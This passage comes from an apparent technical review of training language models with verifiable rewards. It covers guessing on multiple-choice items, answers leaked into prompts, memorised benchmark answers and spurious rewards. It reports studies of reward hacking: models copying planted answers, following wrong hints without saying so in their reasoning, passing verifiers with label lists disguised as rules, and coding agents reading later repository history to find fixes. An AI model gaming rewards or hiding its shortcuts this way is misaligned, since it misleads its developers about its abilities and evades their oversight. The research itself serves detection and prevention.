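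The surrounding text can also reveal the missing passage. In one of the paper's examples, the missing line is a chemical equation for ammonia dissolving in water. The sentence before the gap describes ammonia as a weak base that generates OH⁻ ions. Of the four options printed in the example, only the correct one has OH⁻ among its products, so a model could find it by matching symbols.

Lu and colleagues made 180,000 cybersecurity questions by removing passages from ordinary web pages. Some of the missing passages were easy to infer from context, so the researchers dropped every question that the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts. Training on the remaining questions for 100 steps raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on three cybersecurity tests from 74.55% to 78.99%. About three-quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test, on which the score rose from 63.44%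 to 73.79%.

### Choosing between two responses

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, the model picks the better response from each of about 20,000 pairs, which come from collections of preference judgements. The software shuffles the order of each pair so that neither letter is a safer guess. The developers, at Baidu, dropped pairs that the model judged correctly more than 85% of the time but set no lower limit, so pairs on which the model was only guessing stayed in.

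Training on these questions alone kept the model's final responses very short, because it has to write only a letter after its reasoning. This is a serious fault in a model meant for creative writing. The developers fixed it by mixing in a small number of ordinary writing prompts, which a reward model scored, and giving those scores a weight of 0.1. The method therefore still depends on a reward model, though much less than usual.

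The reported gain of 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter model comes from comparing training runs that used largely different prompts. When both methods used the same prompts, training on two-option questions scored 1.75 points higher (35.60 against 33.85). Nearly half of the 3.29-point gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points. A 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning training gained only 0.50 points and improved on four of the seven benchmarks.

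The same paper also tested whether the preference judgements alone explain the improvement. It used the pairs in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response without reasoning about the choice. This model averaged 33.77, compared with 40.76 for the model trained on the two-option questions. Reasoning about which response is better seems to teach the model something about writing one, even though a guess has a 50% chance of being rewarded.

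### Grouping true and false statements

A proof question such as "Show that there are 15 primes below 50" poses a different problem, because it reveals its own answer. *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes such questions usable by not telling the model being trained whether the statement is true. A language model writes variants of a known theorem that the theorem itself proves or disproves. For instance, if a theorem concludes that $x > 1$, the variant $x > 0$ is true and the variant $x < 1$ is false. A fairly weak model can write these variants because they don't require a new proof.

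The researchers turned 121,000 theorems into 242,000 statements. The model being trained writes a proof or a refutation, ends with "proved" or "disproved", and earns a reward if that word is right. The reward doesn't depend on the proof, apart from checks for garbled or highly repetitive text. The question no longer contains the answer, but a blind guess is now right half the time.

Zhang and colleagues are stricter when they test a model. To pass, it must judge the original theorem and every variant correctly. If there are $k$ statements, each with a 50% chance of a correct guess, and the guesses are independent, then

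$$\Pr[\text{all correct by guessing}] = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

The three test sets average 2.7, 3.5 and 2.9 statements per theorem. Putting these averages into the formula gives 15.4%, 8.8% and 13.4%, but the paper reports chances of 17.4%, 11.2% and 15.4%. The reported chances are probably higher because the number of statements varies between theorems. For example, a theorem with two statements and another with four have an average chance of 15.6%, while two theorems with three statements each have an average chance of 12.5%.

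The same rule could reduce the reward for guessing in training, where *DeepTheorem* rewards each statement separately, but it would also make rewards rarer for genuine attempts. The next table compares blind guessing with an attempt that gets each statement right 80% of the time.

| Statements that must all be right | Guess passes | 80% attempt passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
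| 2 | 25% | 64% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 6.6 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 27 |

The ratio of the two pass rates keeps growing as groups get larger, but the difference between them is largest at two or three statements. In the theories described earlier, that difference determines how strongly training favours the honest attempt. Larger groups also take more compute, since the model must respond to every statement before it can earn one reward.

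The formula fails if the guesses aren't independent. A model that always answers "proved" passes every group that contains only true statements, so each group needs at least one false statement. And if false variants tend to sound unnatural, a model could learn to detect them and get the whole group right without proving anything.

### Questions with several correct options

A multiple-choice question with several correct options is much like a group of true/false statements in a single prompt, because the model has to accept or reject each option. In *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking*, Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 such questions about videos of colliding objects.

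They worried that all-or-nothing grading would discard useful information, so they gave partial credit. If $P$ is the set of options the model names and $G$ is the correct set, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} |P|/|G| & \text{if every option in } P \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When B and D are correct, answering B earns 0.5, answering B and D earns 1, and answering B and C earns nothing.

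Partial credit restores much of the reward for guessing. Suppose $m$ of $n$ options are correct and the model names one at random. It is right with probability $m/n$ and then earns $1/m$, so its average reward is $1/n$, the same as on a question with one correct option. With two correct options out of four, that is 0.25. If the model had to name the exact pair, a random guess would succeed one time in six, even if the model knew that two options were correct. Partial credit also encourages the model to leave out options it is unsure of. If it is certain about B and thinks D is 40% likely to be correct, it earns more on average by naming only B.

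Questions with several correct options are scarce, so Dang and colleagues made more by negating ordinary ones. "Why did the boy pick up one present?" becomes "Why didn't the boy pick up one present?", and the four wrong options become the right ones. This alone doesn't make guessing harder, because a model that names all but one of the five options in a negated question will be right one time in five, as before. The researchers also removed some correct options at random to break the link between negation and long answers. But if one wrong option always remains, a model can still guess by naming all but one, and it will be right more often when there are fewer options.

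Training on questions with several correct options helped in some of their comparisons. On the collision videos, overall accuracy was 41.1%, against 32.6% after training on questions with one correct option. Almost all the improvement came from test questions with several correct options (18.2% to 32.3%), so practice with the format could explain it. With negated questions from another collection, overall accuracy rose from 30.7% to 36.7%, but accuracy on questions with several correct options fell from 12.3% to 9.6%. With a third collection, overall accuracy hardly changed (29.3% to 29.1%).

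The benefit of partial credit depended on the training algorithm. With ordinary GRPO, overall accuracy on the collision videos barely changed (41.1% to 41.2%). With a modified version that gives more weight to the points where a model's responses differ most, partial credit raised accuracy from 42.6% to 50.4%. On MMVU, a separate multiple-choice test about videos, this best-performing model scored 65.8%, while the untrained model scored 65.4% without a chain of thought.

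## Training when the answer is in the prompt

Better distractors make a question harder to guess, but they don't help if the prompt contains the answer, because the model can then copy it every time, however hard the problem is.

Copying a leaked answer competes with honest reasoning more strongly than guessing does, because a copied answer always earns the full reward. Even perfect reasoning could only match it. Suppose 10% of a model's responses copy the answer and the rest are honest attempts, which succeed 5% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.145, and GRPO gives copying an average advantage of +2.43 and honest attempts −0.27. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, honest attempts recovered only when they earned nearly as much as the shortcut, but honest attempts at hard questions earn far less than copying does.

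### How answers get into prompts

Proof requests are the clearest case because they state the result to be proved, and several developers exclude them. Other questions only list the possible answers. For example, a question that asks whether a reaction gives off or absorbs heat has two possible answers, so it is as easy to guess as a yes/no question.

Answers also reach the model through careless data processing. A dataset may store each question with its subject, date and answer, and a faulty script can copy all of it into the prompt. In software tasks, the model works in a copy of a code repository, which may include the history of later changes. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) mention a real case from SWE-bench, a test that asks models to fix reported bugs. Coding agents such as Claude Sonnet 4 looked ahead in the history and found the fix.

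To prevent this in training, Reflection removed later changes from its repositories, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Some tasks require the model to rebuild a feature that another model deleted. For these, Reflection also searched for surviving copies of the deleted code and had other models try to recover them.

According to the report, a leaked answer can also make a task look easier than it is, which distorts the selection of questions by pass rate. If a model can solve a question only 2% of the time but copies the leaked answer in a third of its responses, the pass rate is about 35%, which makes the question look good for training.

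Web search is harder to protect because the model is supposed to find the answer on a page. The problem is pages that reproduce the training question together with its answer. Reflection dropped a question if a text comparison or a judge model found that its wording revealed the answer. It then examined the addresses the model visited during searches and blocked pages whose address matched a known source of answers, such as a dataset, paper or blog. It also blocked pages whose text roughly matched both the question and its answer. The model could still use pages that contained only the answer, such as an encyclopedia article.

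The text comparison and the judge model make up for each other's weaknesses. A text comparison could wrongly flag a question whose answer is 60 if the question contains that number for another reason, and it would miss the answer written as "five dozen". A judge model can handle both cases but also makes mistakes, as Mohl and colleagues found on a similar task.

### Planting answers in mathematics and programming questions

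Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted answers in prompts to see what models would learn. They took 24,379 problems from the *Big-Math* collection and put the correct answer in front of each one, where it looked like a problem number. The prompt told the model to solve the problem itself without cheating. The researchers trained several models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, using an algorithm similar to GRPO. A repeat with GRPO itself gave the same pattern.

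In one problem, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight, earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and pays one carrot for every move. The task is to find the most carrots it can have when it returns to its starting square. The answer is 0, because a knight lands on black every second move and the two carrots it earns there equal what it pays for two moves. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would always pay more than it earned. This reason is wrong and contradicts the calculation, but the answer matches the 0 placed before the problem in the prompt.

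To identify copying, the researchers replaced the planted answer with a wrong one. If the model was right when the prompt contained the correct number but wrong when it contained the incorrect one, they counted the original response as copied. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on planted answers did badly when they replaced or removed the answers.

The programming prompts included a complete solution, with instructions for the model not to use it and to admit to cheating if it did. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the solution and explained the code as if it had written it.

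In another experiment, the planted answer was written as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. A 7-billion-parameter model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps when the answer was a plain number. It took longer when the answer required one, two or three steps of arithmetic, but still came close to the maximum in every case. A model can therefore learn to exploit a leaked answer that a simple text comparison would miss. It did have to write out the arithmetic, which made the copying easier to spot.

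In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and measured the effect on accuracy, which the table gives in per cent. An answer counts as genuinely correct if it stays right when the planted answer is wrong.

| Model | Maths, genuinely correct | Maths, right answer planted | Code, genuinely correct | Code, right answer planted |
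|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without planted answers | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – |
| Early in training with planted answers | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| After training with planted answers | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |

The researchers report that copying reached 92% in mathematics by step 20 and 81% in programming by step 300. These seem to be shares of correct responses, since the last row of the table implies almost the same figures (92% and 80%).

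The drop to 5.7% probably overstates how much mathematical ability the model lost, because a model that copies a wrong answer fails even on problems it could have solved. But the model trained by Wang, Joshi and colleagues also did badly when there was no answer to copy, so it probably did lose some ability.

### Detecting copying by cutting the reasoning short

A model that copies its answer has the answer before it starts to reason. TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues' detection method, looks for this. It cuts a chain of thought off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records how often the forced answers earn the reward. If $\bar r(t)$ is the average reward after a share $t$ of the chain of thought, the score is the area under the curve:

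$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar r(t)\,dt$$

If forced answers are always wrong until the last fifth of the reasoning and always right after that, the score is 0.2. If they are right 90% of the time from the start, the score is 0.9. The researchers flag a response when its score is higher than the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

They compared TRACE with larger language models that checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most of the copying and raises few false alarms. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0 and a 72-billion-parameter model about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model below 0.1. Even in mathematics, the larger model mostly detected logical errors like the one about the carrots, so its score doesn't mean that the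 reasoning openly mentioned copying.

TRACE seems to work less well before copying takes over. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' mathematics experiment, its F1 was at most 0.53 in the early steps. Their own method calculates how training on each response would change the model's weights, and sorts the responses into two groups by the similarity of those changes. A language model then inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the copying. The method scored about 0.75 at step 10.

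They also used the detectors to repair the early model in the table. They collected correct responses, removed the suspicious ones and trained the model to imitate the rest. Genuine accuracy in mathematics rose to 37.1% with their method, 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% with randomly chosen correct responses. In programming, their method reached 23.3%, but TRACE and random selection left the model worse than before, at 15.4% and 15.9%. Training without planted answers gave 48.4% in mathematics and 36.5% in programming, so removing a leak before training works much better than filtering out its effects afterward.

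The filter also helped on multiple-choice logic questions with no planted answers, where the suspicious responses were lucky guesses. Accuracy was 53.5% with the filter and 48.3% with random selection, a difference of 12 questions on a test of 230.

TRACE shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model copied it. The model may have remembered the answer, guessed it or found the problem easy. Wang, Joshi and colleagues noticed that models trained on closed-format questions depend less on their chains of thought, probably because the models guess from the options. The researchers also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hide copying, but they didn't test this.

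They suggest that TRACE can also help find unknown leaks. They divided responses into two groups by score and showed both groups to a language model, which identified the planted problem numbers. But they had told the model that the exploited questions typically had hints at the beginning, which weakens this evidence.

### Rewarding models for following wrong hints

When a planted answer is correct, an extra test is needed to tell whether the model copied it or solved the problem itself. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting wrong answers and rewarding the model for giving them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues used the same design in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They describe the earlier study as showing that models learn to exploit hints systematically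 but rarely mention them.

Turpin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In 90% of the training prompts, they added a hint pointing to a wrong option and rewarded the model for choosing it. In the other 10%, they gave no hint and rewarded the right answer. The seven hints included the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and a block of data with the hinted answer in one of its fields, as if someone had forgotten to remove it.

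They also tested two kinds of training before reinforcement learning. Consistency training teaches the model to ignore hints by having it imitate reasoning it wrote for the same questions without hints. Verbalisation training teaches the model to say when a hint has influenced it, using reasoning that another language model edited to acknowledge the hint. This earlier training used two of the hints, and the table gives results for the other five.

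| Preparation | Mentions the hint, before RL | Mentions the hint, after RL | Follows the hint without saying so, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation training | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The first two columns cover only responses that the hint influenced. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the hints more than 99% of the time. Consistency training had lowered that rate from 10% to 2.5%, but reinforcement learning undid this completely. The resulting model hardly ever disclosed that it was following the hints.

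The 94% for verbalisation training is high, but by the end the model was mentioning hints almost regardless of whether they had influenced its response. The researchers measured how well its statements distinguished responses that a hint had influenced from those it hadn't. On a scale where chance is 50%, this peaked at 77% during training and later fell to 57%.

The training also lowered the unprepared model's accuracy on questions with no hint, from 73% to about 65%. In a separate run, the researchers left three of the hints out of reinforcement learning, and the unprepared model still followed those hints 69% of the time. Training on one kind of leak can thus teach a model to exploit others. Models would probably exploit ordinary leaks less often, because in this experiment honest reasoning went unrewarded on 90% of the prompts.

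In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran a similar experiment with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B and put wrong hints in half the questions. The untrained model often mentioned the hints whether or not it followed them, but after training it disclosed its use of them inconsistently.

The study also tested a way of finding such leaks without changing the model's weights. One language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another and keeps the versions that earn more reward. If the prompts contain leaked answers, the highest-reward instructions tend to describe how to use them, such as by telling the model to look in the answer field. A developer can read these instructions and clean the data before training. Across the study's three tasks, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses from the model as this method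 did. In most runs, the rewriting model had explicit instructions to look for exploits, and the leaks were simple, so the method may miss subtler ones.

### Copying the given cases instead of finding the rule

A prompt that doesn't state the intended answer can still reveal what the verifier will check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to find a rule. The prompt describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. A good response is a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", written in a logic language.

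The ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains in the prompt and checks that the resulting labels are correct. A response that just lists "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" also passes, because it repeats labels the prompt already gives. In some GPT-5 responses, the list was disguised as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars identified by name.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and leave everything else unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. If $T$ is the original task, $\Phi(T)$ the renamed one and $V$ the verifier, a response $H$ is a shortcut when

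$$V(H, T) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(H, \Phi(T)) = 0.$$

The table gives the number of shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and the share of the hardest 250 tasks that each model solved with a genuine rule.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
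| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 |
| Eight models classed as not trained by RLVR | 0–14% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained by RLVR take the shortcut, but their counts support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. Three of the eight rows for RLVR models show no shortcuts, nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts come from GPT-5 nano, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 but more reinforcement learning. However, OLMo-3.1 took the shortcut in only 13 tasks.

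GPT-5 mini took the shortcut more often at higher reasoning effort, even after accounting for the number of tasks it failed to solve. Among the hardest tasks, it took the shortcut in 59 of about 140 unsolved tasks at high effort and 18 of about 190 at medium effort.

The best evidence that the verifier causes the problem comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that checked the renamed task. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each verifier, but the difference is large and appeared where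 the theory predicts it.

Renaming works well here because the rule doesn't depend on the names, so a program can change them without affecting the correct response. In most mathematics problems, changing the numbers also changes the answer, so a developer would need a way to calculate the new one.

### Showing the answer on purpose

Some training methods deliberately show a model the answer, usually to get an explanation it couldn't produce otherwise. A well-known example is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the right answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. The model is later trained to imitate that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt, so it can't learn to look for the answer there.

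The reasoning can still be flawed after the answer is removed. The response about the horse would pass a check of only its final answer, and a model that imitated it would learn to invent a reason when a calculation fails. A developer can reduce this risk by also grading the reasoning, as Baidu did for the worked solutions in its finance project.

Another safeguard is to hide the answer from the model that writes the explanation. To make some of the data Beam trained on before reinforcement learning, Reflection rewrote questions from online posts and had a model answer them without seeing the accepted answer. Reflection then scored the new answers and kept valid ones even if their approach differed from the original. This prevents the model from working backwards from the answer, but it produces no usable explanations for questions the model can't solve, which are the ones where STaR's hints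 are useful.

Showing the model part of a solution can also make a hard problem learnable. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a success. If the first few steps of a solution raise its pass rate to 30%, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs for a learning signal. The hint has to stop before it reveals the result. The developer should also shorten it as the model improves, because otherwise the model will never practise the opening steps.

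Even a partial solution can reveal more than the developer intended, as the text before the gap did in Lu and colleagues' ammonia question.

### How often answers leak by accident

These experiments show what models do with leaks, but they don't measure how common leaks are in real training sets. The planted hints or answers covered all the questions in the main TRACE experiments, 90% in Turpin and colleagues' and half in Biddulph and Carroll's. Reflection describes its web-search checks but doesn't say how many questions they removed.

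The lowest rate tested in these studies was about 25%, in an experiment where Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted answers only in the olympiad problems. The model still learned to copy answers where they appeared, and TRACE detected this with an F1 above 0.8. A much lower rate would presumably slow this learning but might not prevent it, because copying an answer when one is available doesn't reduce the model's reward on questions without one.

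A developer could estimate the rate of leaked answers in a real dataset with fairly little effort. If 1% of questions leaked their answers, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one such question 95% of the time. Checking each source separately would be better, because a faulty script is likely to affect every question it processes, in which case reading a handful of prompts from that source would be enough to notice.

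## Questions whose answers the model already remembers

Removing a leaked answer from the prompt doesn't help if the model remembers the answer. RLVR then rewards recall, and a developer can't detect this by reading the prompt. The pretraining data may have included the question and its solution, in which case RLVR only elicits the memorised answer. Or the model may memorise the answer during RLVR, because training repeats the same question.

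### Completing a problem from its opening words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models only the start of a benchmark problem to check whether they had learned the answer in pretraining. One problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different problem.

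The table gives the share of problems, in per cent, that two models completed exactly. "Qwen" here is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics.

| Test | Problems | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 17.8 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 | 4.8 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
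| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

When given only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. The MATH-500 results are hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data contained many of these problems with their solutions.

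The AIME 2025 problems are newer than both models' training data, yet Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama three when given the first 80% of each problem. Competition problems often end with a stock phrase, such as a request to find $m+n$, which a model can supply without having seen the problem. Both scores fall to zero when the models are given only the first 60%, so the shorter excerpt is a better test of memorization.

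A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model with no completions out of 30 could still have a true rate of almost 10%, and a model that had read a problem in translation or in different words might never reproduce the original text. Even a high score doesn't prove that the model relies on memory when it sees the whole problem, since it may also be able to solve the problem.

Wu and colleagues tested benchmark questions, not training questions. Contamination in a benchmark inflates the measured result of training, whereas contamination in the training set lets a model earn rewards by recall. Both kinds probably occur together, because a web page that reproduces one competition problem is likely to reproduce others, but confirming this would require running the completion test on the training set.

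### Scores that rise under random rewards

Contamination became part of a larger dispute after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. (They call all such rewards "spurious", not only false positives.) The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following number of points.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
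|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single question, used throughout | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To test rewards for wrong answers, the researchers used questions on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from being rewarded by coin flip or for wrong answers, and some got worse.

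If Qwen had memorized the MATH-500 answers, training might only need to make it recall them more often. Shao and colleagues' own AIME results fit this. On the 2024 problems, correct rewards added 15.3 points and rewards assigned by coin flip added 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which the models can't have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 problems, though, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

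Shao and colleagues propose instead that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Coin-flip training eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the total score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

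The researchers also produced much of the gain without any training by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of Llama, OLMo and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. But code isn't the only useful habit, since the MATH-500 gain was as large as before when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only in responses without Python.

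*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved performance on MATH-500 by 19.4%. If that means percentage points, as in the rest of the team's work, it nearly equals the gain from training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without any training before anyone claims it improves reasoning. By that standard, much of the gain from random rewards only makes up for an unusually low starting score.

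### Contamination or existing habits

Wu and colleagues agree that the starting score was too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when its input is in the standard chat format, and they found that most of its apparent gain only restored the score it gets without that format. They still attribute the rest of the gain mainly to contamination, and they tested this by training on arithmetic problems that no model could have seen.

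A program generated long expressions from random numbers, such as $45^2$ minus a nest of fractions plus $81^2$. The researchers trained on 700 expressions with five or ten operations each and tested on 300 more. Since the exact answers have many decimals, they gave partial credit for close ones:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse.

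The experiment makes it unlikely that random rewards can teach arithmetic, but its bare expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in kind as well as in familiarity, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar benchmark problems when they changed the numbers, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored answers. When they retold the problems with a different story, it stopped writing code. The model may have memorised ways of solving familiar problems as well as particular answers, which is a looser kind of contamination.

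Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used coin-flip rewards to train OLMo-2 checkpoints saved at different points before any reinforcement learning, and found that some improved on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Among 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points.

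Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The test score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. A meaningless question has no answer to recall, so the training must have strengthened something more general, perhaps a way of setting out solutions that the instruction triggers. But picking the best run requires knowing the test scores, and a developer who trained once with random rewards would often have gained nothing.

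The researchers also disagree about how rewards decided by a coin flip can move a model in a consistent direction, since good and bad responses are equally likely to be rewarded. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that typically limits a token's probability to within 20% of its old value during one round of updates. A token that starts at 50% can hit the limit in either direction, at 40% or 60%. One that starts at 85% can hit the lower limit but not the upper one, which would be 102%. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in its probability but no increases, so tokens that are already likely become more likely. Wu and colleagues use the same argument to explain how training brings out remembered answers.

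Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that clipping matters. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the random pushes are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is less convincing, because random pushes tend to cancel out while a small bias accumulates. Shao and colleagues saw no consistent gain without clipping, though their results also varied from run to run.

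Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, they put the expected damage at

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

This is the learning signal that correct rewards would have provided and random rewards don't. It is 1.75 both when 14 of 16 responses are correct and when only two are. The formula may help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but losing little signal doesn't raise those scores.

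Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative. A Llama model that had learned to imitate R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. Training without clipping later became unstable. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain such gains, yet they state that both the original Llama and R1 show contamination on MATH-500. The original Llama completed only 3.8% of the problems in Wu and colleagues' test, so any contamination from the original Llama is probably slight.

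None of these explanations excludes the others. Recall probably contributes to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but gains on new problems show that it isn't necessary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treats the question as open.

If rewards assigned by coin flip can add 21 points, a similar rise after training on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of those questions' quality. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2 instead of Qwen2.5 because of concerns about contamination. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it partly on AMC problems. Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete a third of the AMC problems in their test when given the first 60% of each problem. Contamination affects both sides of such a comparison, but it makes small differences harder to interpret.

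### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after Shao and colleagues' training. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Qwen's pattern is what we would expect from a model that was learning to go directly from a question to a stored answer.

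The researchers then looked for the model layers responsible. They restored the weights from before RLVR in part of layers 18 to 20. On the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. The model had scored 78% before RLVR, so this removed more than half of the gain. On MinervaMath, accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, compared with 50% before RLVR. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as clean, it stayed at 70%.

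These results suggest that the layers matter for the gains, but not that the gains come from recall. Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model learned to solve with code could also fit that definition. Oddly, the original model scored 78% on questions it had supposedly got wrong. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of contamination, since Qwen completed only one of its 272 problems when Wu and colleagues showed it 60% of the text. The percentages reported in this test are all even, which suggests samples of 50 questions. The drops would then be six and eight answers.

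A later test in the same paper suppressed the suspected recall mechanism only when a detector found signs of it. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after training, the detector flagged 79, and suppression made 19 answers wrong. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench, which is an encouraging result for it. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, so either the model can recall them in other ways or most didn't depend on recall.

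### Memorising a letter during training

Memorising answers during RLVR is a separate problem, and multiple-choice answers are easy to memorise because each contains so little information. One of four letters takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to store, while a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10. The correct letters for all 22,000 of DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions, at no more than 3 bits each, would fit in about 8 kilobytes. The model also has to recognise each question, but a pretrained model already represents different texts differently.

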